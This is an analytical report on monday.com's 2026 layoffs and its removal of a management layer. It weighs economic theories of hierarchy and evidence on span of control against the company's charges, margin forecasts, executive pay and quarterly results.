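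If the company removes a department head, someone else has to make that manager's decisions. A salesperson may make them with less experience, or they may go to a more senior manager who knows less about the customer. Software can pass on the details of an offer and find similar contracts, but neither it nor the salesperson can settle a dispute with finance without authority from the company. Removing a layer is therefore less risky where its managers mostly relayed information than where they solved problems and settled disputes.

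### Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies

The economist Luis Garicano published the most influential version of the problem-solving theory in 2000. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified form of it to predict how technology changes a hierarchy.

In the model, some problems at work are common and others are rare. Teaching every employee to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so employees learn the common ones and pass the rest to a manager, who knows how to solve them and can help many people. The drawback is that managers produce nothing themselves while they answer questions.

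Let F be the share of problems that employees solve alone, and h the fraction of a manager's time that it would take to help one employee with all of them. Each employee then uses h(1 − F) of a manager's time, so the span of control is:

s = 1 / (h(1 − F))

The firm chooses F, the share of problems employees solve alone, by weighing the cost of training employees against the cost of employing managers. Suppose each employee faces 20 problems a week and solves 16 alone. If each of the other four takes an hour of a manager's time, a manager with 40 hours a week for questions can support ten employees.

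Technology can make knowledge easier to get, for example through a searchable manual that lets employees solve 18 of the 20 problems. Each employee then needs two hours of help a week, so the manager can support 20 people. Employees also make more decisions themselves. Bloom and colleagues compare this with nursing, where computers now let nurses diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

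Technology can also make communication faster, which has nearly the opposite effect on authority. If each question takes half an hour instead of an hour, the span at first rises to 20 as well. But quicker help gives the firm less reason to train its employees, who may then solve only 12 of the 20 problems themselves. Each employee then asks eight half-hour questions, which again take four hours, so the span returns to ten. Managers now decide twice as many problems per employee as before. The paper's example is the ambassador, who once decided matters of war and peace alone and now takes instructions from ministers at home.

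The model therefore predicts that when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, decisions move down the hierarchy and each manager supervises more people. Easier communication moves decisions up instead, and could either increase or decrease the number of people each manager supervises.

### What the theory implies for AI

AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge and to communicate. An agent that marks up a contract may give a junior employee the knowledge to deal with a document that used to go to a senior lawyer, which supports monday.com's stated aim of giving teams more authority. But easier communication, such as through a program that summarises a hundred projects for the chief executive every morning, would help the founders take decisions back. Shared boards could have either effect, since they show a team the information it needs and also show it to everyone above the team.

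The usual argument that AI can replace managers is mostly about communication. Fortune (2026) asks whether companies need as many human coordinators if AI can schedule work, summarise performance reviews, monitor timelines and detect early signs of trouble in a team. In Garicano's model, spending less time on each question does not guarantee that a manager will supervise more people, because the manager may end up answering more questions.

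Several recent papers model how AI affects hierarchies. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), when a firm is free to redesign itself after adopting AI, its best structure never has more layers than its old one. If the firm removes layers and keeps the same capacity at the bottom, its average span must grow, for the same reason as in the table above.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) adds a limit on the span. AI takes over routine coordination, but some important decisions still need a person, and these take a fixed minimum share of a manager's time for each direct report. If that share is f, the span can approach 1/f but never exceed it. If each employee needs 5% of a manager's time, the limit is 20 direct reports, however good the software becomes. The span of 10.7 that removes a full level in the table is possible only if each employee needs no more than about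 9% of a manager's time, or just under four hours of a 40-hour week.

A third model predicts that spans will narrow before they widen. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) considers a firm with workers and the experts who help them. When AI can automate only a little, the firm needs fewer workers but about as many experts, so each expert supports fewer people. Once AI can automate much more, the firm employs more knowledgeable workers, who need less help, so the number of experts falls faster than the number of workers. In an extreme case, every worker has complete knowledge and the firm needs no separate experts.

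These papers differ mainly over whose work AI takes over first. If AI starts with individual contributors, as in the third model, a company that lays off staff because of AI would at first have more managers per employee. The company would become flatter only if it also chose to remove managers. All three papers derive their results from assumptions, so they can show which conditions lead to flatter firms but not whether those conditions hold at any particular company.

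### Evidence from earlier technology

Bloom and colleagues tested the two predictions with data from before generative AI. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms. The researchers matched about 1,000 of those firms, in the United States and seven European countries, with records of the technology they used. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing.

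The questions covered how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. Interviewers also asked how much say production workers had over their tasks and pace, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

The study used two kinds of software as indicators of easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems help plant managers by combining a company's data on orders, stock, staff and finance, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing programs help production workers. The study used intranets, the private networks that link a company's sites, as the indicator of easier communication.

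The results mostly matched the theory. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and almost exactly that much less in firms with intranets. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers and a wider span of control for the plant manager. Intranets had no statistically significant effect on span of control, consistent with the theory's prediction of no clear effect.

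But the change in spans was very small. Bloom and colleagues calculated that a 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing software would widen a plant manager's span by 0.4%, partly because few firms already used such software. For a manager with ten direct reports, that is an extra 0.04 of a person. The study supports the direction of Garicano's prediction but gives no reason to think that better software alone would let managers supervise twice as many people.

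Cause and effect are also harder to establish for spans than for autonomy. A firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP, so the researchers used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader SAP is based, to isolate the software's effect. Firms nearer the town were more likely to use ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they were organised, and their plant managers had more autonomy. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications prices between countries. They had no comparable method for design and manufacturing software, so its link with wider spans remains a correlation.

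### Where authority goes when layers disappear

Large American firms became flatter in the late twentieth century, without modern AI. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) studied more than 300 of them, using records from 1986 to 1999. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. NBER's summary of the research, *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, adds that the number of middle managers fell and pay differences between levels grew.

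Rajan and Wulf interpreted this as a delegation of authority. More division heads became officers of the company, and those who moved closer to the chief executive received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. A chief executive with many direct reports also has less time to supervise each one.

Julie Wulf later came to a different view, concluding in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that the top of the firm was making more of the decisions. She found that chief executives had also begun directly supervising more heads of central functions, such as finance and human resources. Removing a layer can shift decisions to the top because the chief executive hears directly from people who used to report through someone else, and can intervene earlier.

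Both interpretations start from much the same organisation charts, so a chart with fewer layers cannot show whether teams have gained authority. monday.com promised both fewer layers and more authority for teams, but it could deliver the first without the second. The research from this period also covers only the top of the hierarchy and has little on team leaders and department heads, the managers most employees deal with.

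### Layers, profits and AI adoption

Ewens and Giroud measured whole hierarchies, using the online CVs of about seven million employees at 3,128 listed US firms from 2016 to 2023. They had no data on who reported to whom, so they used an algorithm to rank the jobs in each firm by how people moved between them. The algorithm put jobs with frequent sideways moves between them in the same layer. By this measure, the average firm had 9.5 layers and the median firm had eight.

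Those numbers cannot be compared with the levels in the table. The median firm in the sample had only about 710 employees, so it would have 3.6 levels below the chief executive if each manager had six direct reports. The measure probably counts junior and senior engineers as separate layers even if they report to the same manager. A company can therefore remove a layer of managers and keep all of these ranks.

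The study offers weak evidence that adopting AI flattens firms. Ewens and Giroud compared each firm with itself over time and found that it had fewer layers when a larger share of its job advertisements related to AI. All four versions of their AI measure gave this result, but the versions overlap, so their agreement adds little evidence. Each result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if AI adoption had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about one time in ten.

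Job advertisements also show which firms were hiring AI specialists, not whether managers were using AI in their own work. The data end in 2023, when generative AI was still new in most companies. Tania Babina and colleagues, cited in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, likewise found that firms investing in AI shifted towards flatter structures, with proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. But Ewens and Giroud took their AI measures from that group, so the two studies are not fully independent.

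Only 18% of firms changed their number of layers during the period, and three-quarters of the changes were increases. The average across all listed firms still fell, perhaps mainly because the mix of firms changed as some joined the stock market and others left. Existing companies that set out to remove layers, as monday.com did, were a small minority in this sample.

Compared with others of similar size in the same industry and year, firms with more layers also had higher returns on assets, wider profit margins and less volatile operating results. They earned less revenue per employee and spent more on overheads and wages. Managers may solve enough problems to justify their cost, or profitable firms may be able to afford more of them. Ewens and Giroud caution that these are correlations, so they don't show that removing a layer would reduce profit. But they are evidence against the assumption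 that flatter companies are normally more profitable.

Another of their findings suggests that AI could give a company reasons to add layers as well as remove them. Pharmaceutical firms increased their number of layers by about 4% after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when they faced a difficult scientific problem and a surge in demand. Garicano's theory predicts this response, because harder problems make specialist problem-solvers more valuable. By the same logic, the extra help monday.com's customers now need is not in itself a reason to have fewer experienced managers.

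### Faster decisions and busier managers

None of these studies measured how long decisions took, so the claim that flattening speeds them up rests largely on reasoning that fewer approvals mean less waiting, and on experience at individual companies. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants to flatten Meta's management structure*, an essay on Meta's 2023 layoffs, Stephenson (2023) argues that hierarchies handle routine work reliably but adapt poorly to rapid change, and associates flat structures with speed and innovation.

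Stephenson also cites an estimate by the management scholars Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini that bureaucracy cost the US economy $3 trillion a year in lost output, about 17% of the total. The estimate covers all kinds of waste and rigidity, so it doesn't show what a company would gain by removing one layer.

Busier managers can cancel out the gain in speed. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. The average time from request to answer is the average handling time divided by the share of the manager's time that is free. Suppose a request needs approval from two managers in turn, each of whom is busy half the time and spends an average of one hour handling it. Each takes two hours to answer on average, so the two approvals take four. If the company removes one manager and the other becomes busy 90% of the time, the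 average rises to ten hours.

The company can keep a request out of the queue by letting the team decide. Flattening is therefore much more likely to save time if the company gives teams real authority at the same time.

Surveys suggest that many managers have little time to spare. According to Harter, the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Fortune overstated Gallup's figure when it reported that the average had nearly doubled since 2013. A minority of very large teams accounts for much of the recent rise. About 13% of managers have 25 or more direct reports, while two-thirds have fewer than ten.

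In Gallup's US study, 97% of managers also did some individual contributor work, which took up a median of 40% of their time. Managers who spent more than that share on it were less involved in and enthusiastic about their work, and the difference was greater for those with larger teams. In the earlier example, a manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on individual contributor work has 24 hours left for questions, which is enough for six employees rather than ten.

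Companies that remove management layers often expect the remaining managers to manage more people and also do more of the work themselves. In Gallup's data, that combination caused the most difficulty. Managers Gallup rated as highly talented coped better even with very large teams, and Harter concludes that talent matters more than team size. Gallup sells the tests that companies use to identify such managers, which is a reason for some caution.

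### Coaching and promotion

Employees lose regular contact with an experienced manager who has too many people to look after. Harter reports on seven Gallup studies with a total of 44,025 responses. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with only one in four of the other employees. Some of this gap may exist because people who like their work find their manager's comments more meaningful.

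Harter considers 15 to 30 minutes a week per employee enough for such a conversation. That takes a manager with six direct reports between one and a half and three hours a week, and a manager with 11 up to five and a half. Most managers could fit this in, so a wider span does not have to end coaching. But hiring, approvals and urgent questions also take more time as a team grows, and a manager can postpone a conversation about someone's development more easily than a decision a customer is waiting for.

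Working from home seems to make large teams harder to manage. Among managers who worked remotely or split their time between home and office, engagement fell as the number of direct reports rose. The effect was minimal for managers who worked entirely on site.

Flattening also removes jobs that employees might have hoped to be promoted to. In the illustrative firm, about 17 of every 100 people manage someone before the layoffs, and between 12 and 13 do after the layoffs and an increase in the span to eight. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers promoted more people from within, hired fewer from outside, and kept employees longer. The prospect of promotion may be part of why employees stayed, although stable companies may also tend to develop more layers.

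A company can promote people without making them managers by creating senior grades for individual contributors, with higher pay and harder work. This keeps a career path open and gives junior staff experienced colleagues to learn from. But these senior staff do not replace everything a manager does, because a senior engineer may explain a technical problem to a colleague but have no say over that colleague's pay, workload or next job.

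### Informal hierarchies

When a company removes managers, some employees still have more influence than others. They may have been there longer, know the founders or control something that everyone needs. Stephenson notes that organisations that tried flatter structures have had staff conflicts, unclear roles and unofficial hierarchies, and that some returned to formal ones. The online retailer Zappos eliminated all its managers in 2014 and later slowly added some back. A few companies have kept very flat structures, including the game developer Valve, where employees choose their own projects, but Stephenson describes the list of successes as short.

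In a study of video-game start-ups, the management professor Saerom (Ronnie) Lee found that a flat structure can encourage creativity and experimentation early on, but can also lead to conflict, poor coordination and commercial failure, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton. Without managers, employees may pursue ideas endlessly or compete for the best projects. Lee said that men, usually the majority in such firms, tend to gain influence when there are no managers and take the most promising work for themselves.

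Some job seekers seem to expect such problems. In a field experiment with 8,000 job candidates, Lee and co-authors found that advertising a flat structure reduced women's share of the applicants by 25%. This contradicts the common belief that women prefer flat companies, but it does not show how women fare inside them, because the experiment tested how a start-up presents itself to applicants.

Lee's findings apply only partly to monday.com. The successful start-ups usually introduced managers when they reached 20 or 30 employees, and we can infer little about the difference between, say, four layers of managers and three from the difference between one layer and none. A company of about 2,500 people that removes one layer still has a formal hierarchy to settle disputes.

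The comparison is closer for a small team led day to day by an experienced individual contributor, because the leader's authority depends largely on whether colleagues accept it. This can work well while the team agrees. But when two people want the same project, the formal manager who has to choose between them may know little about either one's work.

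## Whether the restructuring was a cost cut

Removing a layer of managers usually saves a company money, whether or not it speeds up decisions. monday.com's management told employees that "improving margins was not the purpose of this decision", according to CTech, and promised to reinvest "the vast majority of the savings" in people, products, AI and growth. On the same day, the company told investors to expect a higher profit margin for 2026.

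The restructuring certainly cuts monday.com's payroll. It is harder to tell whether the company will spend less overall and how much of the saving will become profit.

### The charges

The fullest account of the Form 6-K is in Benzinga's *monday.com Slashes 20% of Jobs to Double Down on AI* (2026). The company expected net charges of $45 million to $55 million, mostly in the second half of 2026, made up of:

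- $30 million to $35 million for severance, benefits and related costs
- $30 million to $35 million for office space impairments
- a reduction of about $15 million for share-based pay credits

The company has to pay most of the severance in cash. An impairment is a write-down a company makes when it expects to get less use from an asset than its accounts assume. Writing down a lease takes no new cash, but the company normally keeps paying rent until the lease ends or it finds a subtenant.

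The credits involve no cash either. A company records the cost of employees' shares gradually, before the employees own them, and reverses some of that cost when employees leave without receiving the shares. A net credit of $15 million suggests that departing staff gave up a lot of stock, even after the accelerated vesting the founders promised.

The office charge is as large as the one for severance. In March monday.com was planning to add 118,000 square feet in Tel Aviv. CTech reported that by July the company had postponed a 1,000-square-metre expansion at one tower and was temporarily taking three floors in another. The postponed expansion is less than a tenth of the space planned in March, so the write-down probably covers other space too. The write-down is some evidence that monday.com didn't expect to need the space again soon.

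### Two points of margin

In the same announcement, monday.com raised its forecast for 2026 non-GAAP operating margin from about 13% to about 15%. This margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding share-based pay and restructuring charges. It was 14% in 2025, according to *monday.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Results* (2026), so the company went from expecting the margin to fall in 2026 to expecting it to rise.

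On revenue of about $1.465 billion, a 13% margin gives a profit of $190 million and a 15% margin gives $220 million, a difference of about $29 million. Both percentages are rounded, so the true change could be anywhere between $15 million and $44 million.

Layoffs look more profitable under the non-GAAP margin, which excludes severance but includes the salary savings as soon as people leave the payroll. Under standard accounting rules, the restructuring would reduce profit in 2026 because the net charges exceed $29 million.

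### How much the layoffs save in 2026

monday.com's quarterly results divide costs by department and do not show pay separately. The best starting point is therefore a figure Glazer gave on the August earnings call, when he put the annualised saving at $100 million. The LSEG transcript describes this as a saving "from a growth perspective", which is probably a mishearing of "gross", since Glazer went on to explain that reinvestment would reduce it.

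Divided among 620 people, $100 million comes to about $161,000 each, which is plausible for a software company. monday.com's total second-quarter costs, excluding share-based pay, equalled $384,000 a year per employee, but they included advertising, computing and rent. If the $100 million also includes some rent, the average saving in pay is lower than $161,000.

Only part of the saving falls in 2026. On 22 July, 5.3 months of the year were left, and few people leave the payroll on the day of an announcement. Israeli employees were entitled to a hearing first, and CTech's *Monday's founders are getting a raise* places the hearings shortly before 6 August. Notice periods would delay the saving further. The table shows how much the 2026 saving depends on when employees leave the payroll.

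| Average date of leaving the payroll | Months saved in 2026 | Saving | Left after a $29 million rise in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 5.3 | $44 million | $15 million |
| 31 August | 4 | $33 million | $4 million |
| 30 September | 3 | $25 million | −$4 million |

If the layoffs produced the whole rise in the margin forecast, monday.com could reinvest at most about a third of this year's saving, which is not a vast majority. It could reinvest about an eighth if employees left, on average, at the end of August.

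If the company reinvested 80% of a $33 million saving, it would keep less than $7 million as profit, or under half a point of margin. Something else would have to account for the other point and a half.

### What else could have raised the forecast

The most likely explanation is that monday.com was already doing better than it had forecast. Its non-GAAP operating profit was $49.0 million in the first quarter and $61.1 million in the second, or 15.4% of revenue for the first half, before the layoffs. Its margin would have had to fall below 11% in the second half for the company to finish the year at 13%, and needed to be only 14.6% for it to finish at 15%.

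Management knew most of this on 22 July, three weeks after the quarter ended, and could probably have raised the forecast that day without dismissing anyone. The first-half figures make the higher margin target much weaker evidence of an efficiency drive than it looks, though Ynetnews' *Monday.com made its AI bet, now investors want their 'pound of flesh'* treats it as strong evidence.

Exchange rates explain less of the increase. They took about 2.1 points off the margin in the second quarter, mainly because of the strong shekel, but monday.com assumed they would take off one to two points for the year both before and after the announcement. A shift within that range could account for up to a point of the increase, though the company did not report a shift.

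The layoffs also do not look like a response to the cost of shekel salaries. Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath* reports that 1,729 of Monday.com's employees, about 55%, worked in Israel at the end of 2025. Israel's share of the layoffs was 56%. A company trying to reduce its shekel salary costs would probably have laid off a larger share of its staff there than elsewhere.

Glazer attributed at least part of the increase in the 2026 margin to the restructuring. In August, Derrick Wood of TD Cowen asked him where the company would reinvest and what would happen to margins the following year. Glazer replied that the company had already raised the 2026 margin, and added, "This is only because we have partial year benefit of the restructuring". He may have meant that the restructuring was the only reason for the increase, or that the increase was small because the benefit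 covered only part of the year.

### Whether the savings go back into the business

By August, monday.com expected a margin of about 16%. Its forecasts imply spending of about $632 million in the second half of the year, up from $606 million in the first, excluding share-based pay and restructuring charges. The company therefore planned to increase overall spending on this measure by about 4%, even with a fifth fewer people.

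The restructuring was a cost cut compared with the forecast Monday.com gave in May. A 13% margin would have meant spending about $668 million in the second half. The August figure is about $36 million lower, which is within the range of payroll savings in the table.

How much of the saving monday.com is reinvesting depends on how realistic its May forecast was. If the company intended to spend $668 million, most of this year's saving is going to profit. If it would have beaten that forecast anyway, much of the saving on pay is funding other things. Glazer's answer to Wood supports the first view and the first-half results support the second, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

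The company may also need time to reinvest the saving, because a salary stops when someone leaves but hiring a replacement with different skills can take months. The promise had no deadline, and the 2027 accounts will be a better test of it than the 2026 accounts. Glazer expects the margin to widen again in 2027, which is compatible with heavy reinvestment only if revenue grows fast enough.

What the company counts as reinvestment also matters. Glazer listed talent, products and AI, and said there was "a lot of cost related to AI". Management could count the computing bill for customers' agents as reinvestment, although it is also an ordinary cost of providing the product. Headcount is expected to end the year about 20% lower, so little of the money can go towards additional staff in 2026.

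monday.com did not need the layoffs to pay for new projects. It had $1.07 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after spending $182 million on its own shares in the second quarter alone. In June it had also set aside up to $200 million for a fund to invest in AI start-ups, according to Ynetnews. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for the cuts. That leaves the organisational reasons the founders gave, and the pressure from investors for better margins.

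Monday.com told the press that the restructuring was not a short-term cost-cutting measure, and the figures for 2026 support that claim. Severance will cost $30 million to $35 million, about as much as the company is likely to save in pay this year, so it gains little cash in 2026. The full saving of $100 million a year begins in 2027, and how the company uses it will show whether its broader denial of cost-cutting was true.

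### What Zinman said in June

This denial is harder to accept because management had made another one shortly before. Weizberg reported that in June Zinman predicted AI would only increase headcount, rejected Wix's example, and promised that monday.com was not replacing its staff. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would cut 620 jobs. CTech wrote that management had spent months denying that it was considering layoffs.

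The prediction that AI would increase headcount was already doubtful in June. In May, Glazer had forecast that headcount would stay flat because of AI productivity, and the company shrank by 42 people between the end of March and the end of June.

Zinman may have changed his mind in the intervening weeks, or he may have known that a cut was coming. The chief executive of a listed company cannot freely reveal a layoff before the board has approved it, but Zinman could have declined to make predictions. Employees who relied on what he said had less time to look for other work.

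The rejection of Wix as an example also became less convincing in July. Wix had explained its cuts partly by the need to become leaner and faster, and monday.com gave much the same reason for its restructuring. Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, is an independent director of monday.com, so the board was familiar with Wix's cuts.

According to Weizberg, the company maintained in response that the July layoffs were not an efficiency measure. That addresses its motive but doesn't explain the forecast. Avi Eyal, a director whose investment firm has made more than $1 billion from monday.com, gave a fuller defence in CTech's *Monday handled the layoffs in the best possible way*. He conceded that the company had waited "relatively long", which he said was because it had always employed fewer people relative to revenue than its competitors. If so, the company had less excess to cut than critics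 assume, and its change of mind is harder to explain.

### The founders' pay

Two weeks after the layoffs, shareholders voted on a plan to roughly double the pay of both chief executives, Mann and Zinman. According to The Jerusalem Post's *After firing 600 workers monday.com CEOs seek double pay*, each received $7.3 million in 2025. If they meet their targets, each will receive $10.4 million in 2027, $13.9 million in 2028 and $14.6 million in 2029.

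Very little of that is salary. Their base pay rises by 19% in 2027, to 110,000 shekels a month, and by smaller amounts in the next two years. Shares make up as much as $13.65 million of the 2029 total. The performance-based part of the share award falls from 70% to 60%, while its maximum payout doubles to 200% of target. The company said that the two men had earned an average of 113.5% under its existing formula over the previous three years, but that a cap had limited them to 100%.

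Almost 99% of the votes were in favour of the CEO pay packages, according to CTech's *Monday shareholders back $14 million CEO pay packages despite layoffs*. Mann owns 11.5% of the company and Zinman 4.1%, so their shares cannot account for such a wide margin.

The founders asked for more money before dismissing a fifth of the staff, not afterward as some coverage suggested. In *שיטת מאנדיי*, an analysis for Globes, Habib-Valdhorn and Gilead (2026) found the request in a document the company filed with the US regulator shortly before the layoffs. They cited the request and the public promises not to cut jobs as reasons to question the founders' judgment and the company's culture.

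monday.com told its employees that the two decisions were unrelated. It called the increase a periodic update, the first since the company went public five years earlier, that would bring the founders' pay to market levels, according to Gilead (2026), in *במאנדיי מסבירים לעובדים*. CTech reported that work on the plan had begun about six months earlier, in the winter. This supports the company's reply, since it was still planning to hire at the time. It also means that the board was preparing a large raise while management was getting ready to withdraw its revenue target for 2027.

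The pay plan is weak evidence of a cost cut. It starts in 2027, and by 2029 it would add about $14.6 million a year for the two men together, roughly a seventh of the annualised saving from the layoffs. Most of the increase is in shares, which the non-GAAP margin excludes. Shareholders, who approved the plan, bear most of the expense through dilution.

The founders had a larger financial interest in the share price long before this plan. Mann's stake was worth about $357 million in late July, based on Globes' figure of $3.1 billion for the company's market value. A 10% rise in the share price would have added $36 million to the value of his stake, more than two years of the proposed pay. He therefore had a reason to please investors with a better margin even without the new pay package.

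### The charge of AI washing

The day after the announcement, Globes raised the possibility of AI washing in general terms, saying that companies may find it convenient to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Habib-Valdhorn and Gilead described monday.com's own talk of the AI era as excuses.

The restructuring can also be explained as a cost cut. The company added 647 people in 2025, as CTech pointed out, and laid off almost as many in 2026. Growth had slowed and the share price had collapsed. In sales, the cuts fell partly on staff who dealt with small customers. Executives had blamed the weakness of that business mainly on the price of online advertising, so AI is the least convincing part of the company's explanation for cutting those jobs.

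Eyal accepted some of this when CTech asked whether technology companies were using AI as an excuse. "There are certainly leftovers from 2021", he said, a year when the industry was hiring heavily. But he thought AI mattered more, because companies now needed different workers, such as engineers who help customers adopt it, and as they use more AI, "some roles are no longer required". Eyal, a director, was speaking about the industry in general, but his view that AI makes some jobs unnecessary differs from the company's denial that it is replacing people with AI.

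According to Ynetnews, the founders denied in their letter that they were trying to get the old workload out of a smaller staff. The site found the denial hard to sustain and compared monday.com with other companies whose per-seat pricing is under threat from AI. On that view, AI did cause the layoffs, because it made investors fear for revenue, even if no software took over anyone's work. This explanation is therefore not quite a charge of AI washing.

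AI is a more persuasive explanation for the restructuring than cost cutting. monday.com rebuilt its product and changed its pricing around AI before it cut any jobs, which it would have had little reason to do if AI were only a pretext. Ynetnews is wrong to include the new pricing among the signs of an efficiency drive, because pricing affects how the company earns money, not what it spends.

The denial that AI is replacing people also deserves some caution because a company trying to satisfy both investors and employees would play down replacement whether or not it was happening. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes chief executives as increasingly careful about connecting AI with job cuts. In 2024, by contrast, the payments company Klarna advertised that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Investors still want proof that spending on AI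 pays off, but employees do not want to hear that their leaders are thinking of replacing them.

### The share price on 22 July

On the day of the announcement, Benzinga wrote that the shares rose nearly 2%, while Ynetnews wrote that they fell more than 4%. The two reports almost certainly describe the share price at different hours.

Benzinga reported that the shares rose 1.87%, to $74.20, in premarket trading. The Ynetnews article is an English version of *המשקיעים דורשים את ליטרת הבשר שלהם* (Shahaf, 2026), which the Israeli site ynet published at 10:03 a.m. New York time, 33 minutes after the Nasdaq opened. If Ynetnews's figure comes from the original article, the shares rose slightly on the first headlines and then fell once regular trading began. Both figures describe only part of the day, since neither report covers the close.

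Two later headlines report opposite share price moves. Webull published *monday.com (MNDY) Is Down 8.4% After Major AI‑Driven Restructuring And Layoffs*, and Simply Wall St followed on 1 August with *monday.com (MNDY) Is Up 12.6% After 20% Layoffs* (2026). Neither specifies a period in its opening summary, so neither number can be assumed to show the reaction on 22 July.

The shares rose by roughly a quarter over the next two weeks. They were down about 50% since January at the time of the layoff announcement, and about 38% by 6 August, according to Gilead. Investors may have come to like the higher margin forecast, but software shares were moving sharply for other reasons too. In early August Atlassian rose 30% after its results, and HubSpot fell by a similar amount after a weak forecast.

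## monday.com's results after the restructuring

monday.com has published two sets of quarterly results since it announced the layoffs, on 10 August and 9 November 2026. The first covers a quarter that ended three weeks before the announcement, so only the second offers any evidence about the new organisation. Profit in that quarter was far above the company's forecast, but management reported disruption in sales and customer support and expected growth to slow.

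### The second quarter

Revenue rose 22% to $364.6 million in the second quarter, and exchange rates contributed about 1.1 points of that growth, according to *monday.com Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). ARR from AI products doubled from the first quarter, and its share of net new ARR, the amount by which total ARR grew, rose from about 10% to 17%. Mann and Zinman said these early results reinforced their conviction and that they were building "a faster, flatter company". Growing AI sales may support their change of product, but the old organisation made those sales, so they can't be evidence for the flattening.

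The quarter also included $21.4 million of restructuring charges. Without them, monday.com's operating loss of $1.5 million under standard accounting rules would have been a profit of about $20 million. CTech's *Monday is doing almost everything right. Wall Street still isn't convinced* (2026) reported that most of the charge was a write-down of office space and fittings in Israel that the company no longer needed after abandoning plans to expand its workforce. Since the charge falls in the second quarter, the company had probably given up those plans by the end of June, the same month Zinman told employees that AI would only increase headcount. That does not prove it had already decided on layoffs, because Glazer's May forecast of flat headcount could also explain why it dropped the expansion.

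Growth had shown signs of slowing before the layoffs too. Deferred revenue, which is mostly money customers have paid for service they have not yet received, fell by $3.5 million during the quarter, after rising by $18.4 million in the same quarter of 2025. On the August call, Taylor McGinnis of UBS noted that monday CRM, monday dev and monday service had together added less ARR than in past quarters. Glazer preferred to judge the business by the value of signed contracts it had yet to fulfil, which had grown 34% in a year.

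Revenue beat analysts' estimates by about $10 million, but monday.com kept its full-year forecast at roughly $1.47 billion. Glazer said the layoffs would have a short-term impact and he did not want to raise the forecast with "execution risk that hasn't fully played out yet", according to LSEG. Management therefore expected the restructuring to reduce revenue somewhat at first.

CTech also quoted Mann as saying that the cuts had reached almost all departments and were affecting the company's operations. The remark is not in LSEG's transcript of the call, so it may be a loose translation or come from another conversation. If accurate, it is the broadest description an executive has given of which departments had layoffs.

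### The third quarter

Revenue rose about 19% in the third quarter of 2026, to $377.5 million from the $316.9 million reported a year earlier in *monday.com Announces Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). FinancialContent's *monday.com's (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026) reported non-GAAP earnings per share of $2.14, compared with the $1.37 analysts expected. The table compares the quarter with the previous one and with the company's August forecast. Spending here means revenue minus non-GAAP operating profit.

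| | Second quarter | Third quarter, August forecast | Third quarter, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $364.6 million | $368–370 million | $377.5 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 22% | 16–17% | 19% |
| Non-GAAP operating profit | $61.1 million | $57–59 million | $89.4 million |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 17% | about 16% | 24% |
| Spending | $304 million | about $311 million | $288 million |

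monday.com's operating profit was about $31 million above the middle of its forecast. Higher revenue accounts for at most $8.5 million of that, and the rest came from spending less than planned. The company made the forecast 19 days after announcing the layoffs, so the forecast should already have included most of the savings on pay. Employees may have left sooner than the company assumed, or it may have spent less on advertising, hiring or computing.

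Spending also fell by about $15 million from the second quarter. Glazer's August figure of $100 million in annual savings equals $25 million a quarter, or at most $19 million for the part of the third quarter after 22 July. The layoffs could therefore explain the whole fall, in which case the company had reinvested little of the saving by the end of September. Its August forecasts implied spending of about $632 million in the second half of the year, which would require $344 million in the fourth quarter, 19% more than in the third.

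Earnings per share rose more than profit because monday.com bought back shares. By the second quarter, its diluted share count was already about 17% lower than a year earlier. Analysts knew about the buybacks, so the buybacks do not explain why earnings beat estimates by so much.

Free cash flow fell to about $16 million, or 4.2% of revenue, from $52 million in the second quarter. Severance payments may explain part of the fall, because the company's measure of free cash flow does not exclude them. Alpha Spread's *Monday.Com Ltd* put adjusted free cash flow at $92.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, so the drop from a year earlier was about twice as large.

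monday.com forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $380 million to $382 million, about 14% more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026's Final Quarter* (2026) reported that the company cited spending on sales to large customers, product development and AI, as well as "near-term operational headwinds" from becoming an AI-first company.

Globes reported that the company had raised its forecast for the year, but the increase came entirely from the third quarter. For the fourth quarter, the company now expects about $4 million less revenue than the roughly $385 million its August forecasts implied. Revenue would then grow by only about 1% from the third quarter to the fourth, compared with 5% in 2025. Management's forecasts have been cautious, though. If the company beats its fourth-quarter forecast by as much as it beat the last one, revenue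 will be nearly 17% higher than a year earlier.

### Headcount and speed

The company expected to complete most of the restructuring in the second half of the year, according to Webull (2026). FinancialContent's account of the third-quarter results gives no headcount for the end of September. If all 620 people had left by then and nobody else had joined or left, about 2,550 employees would have remained, down from 3,018 a year earlier.

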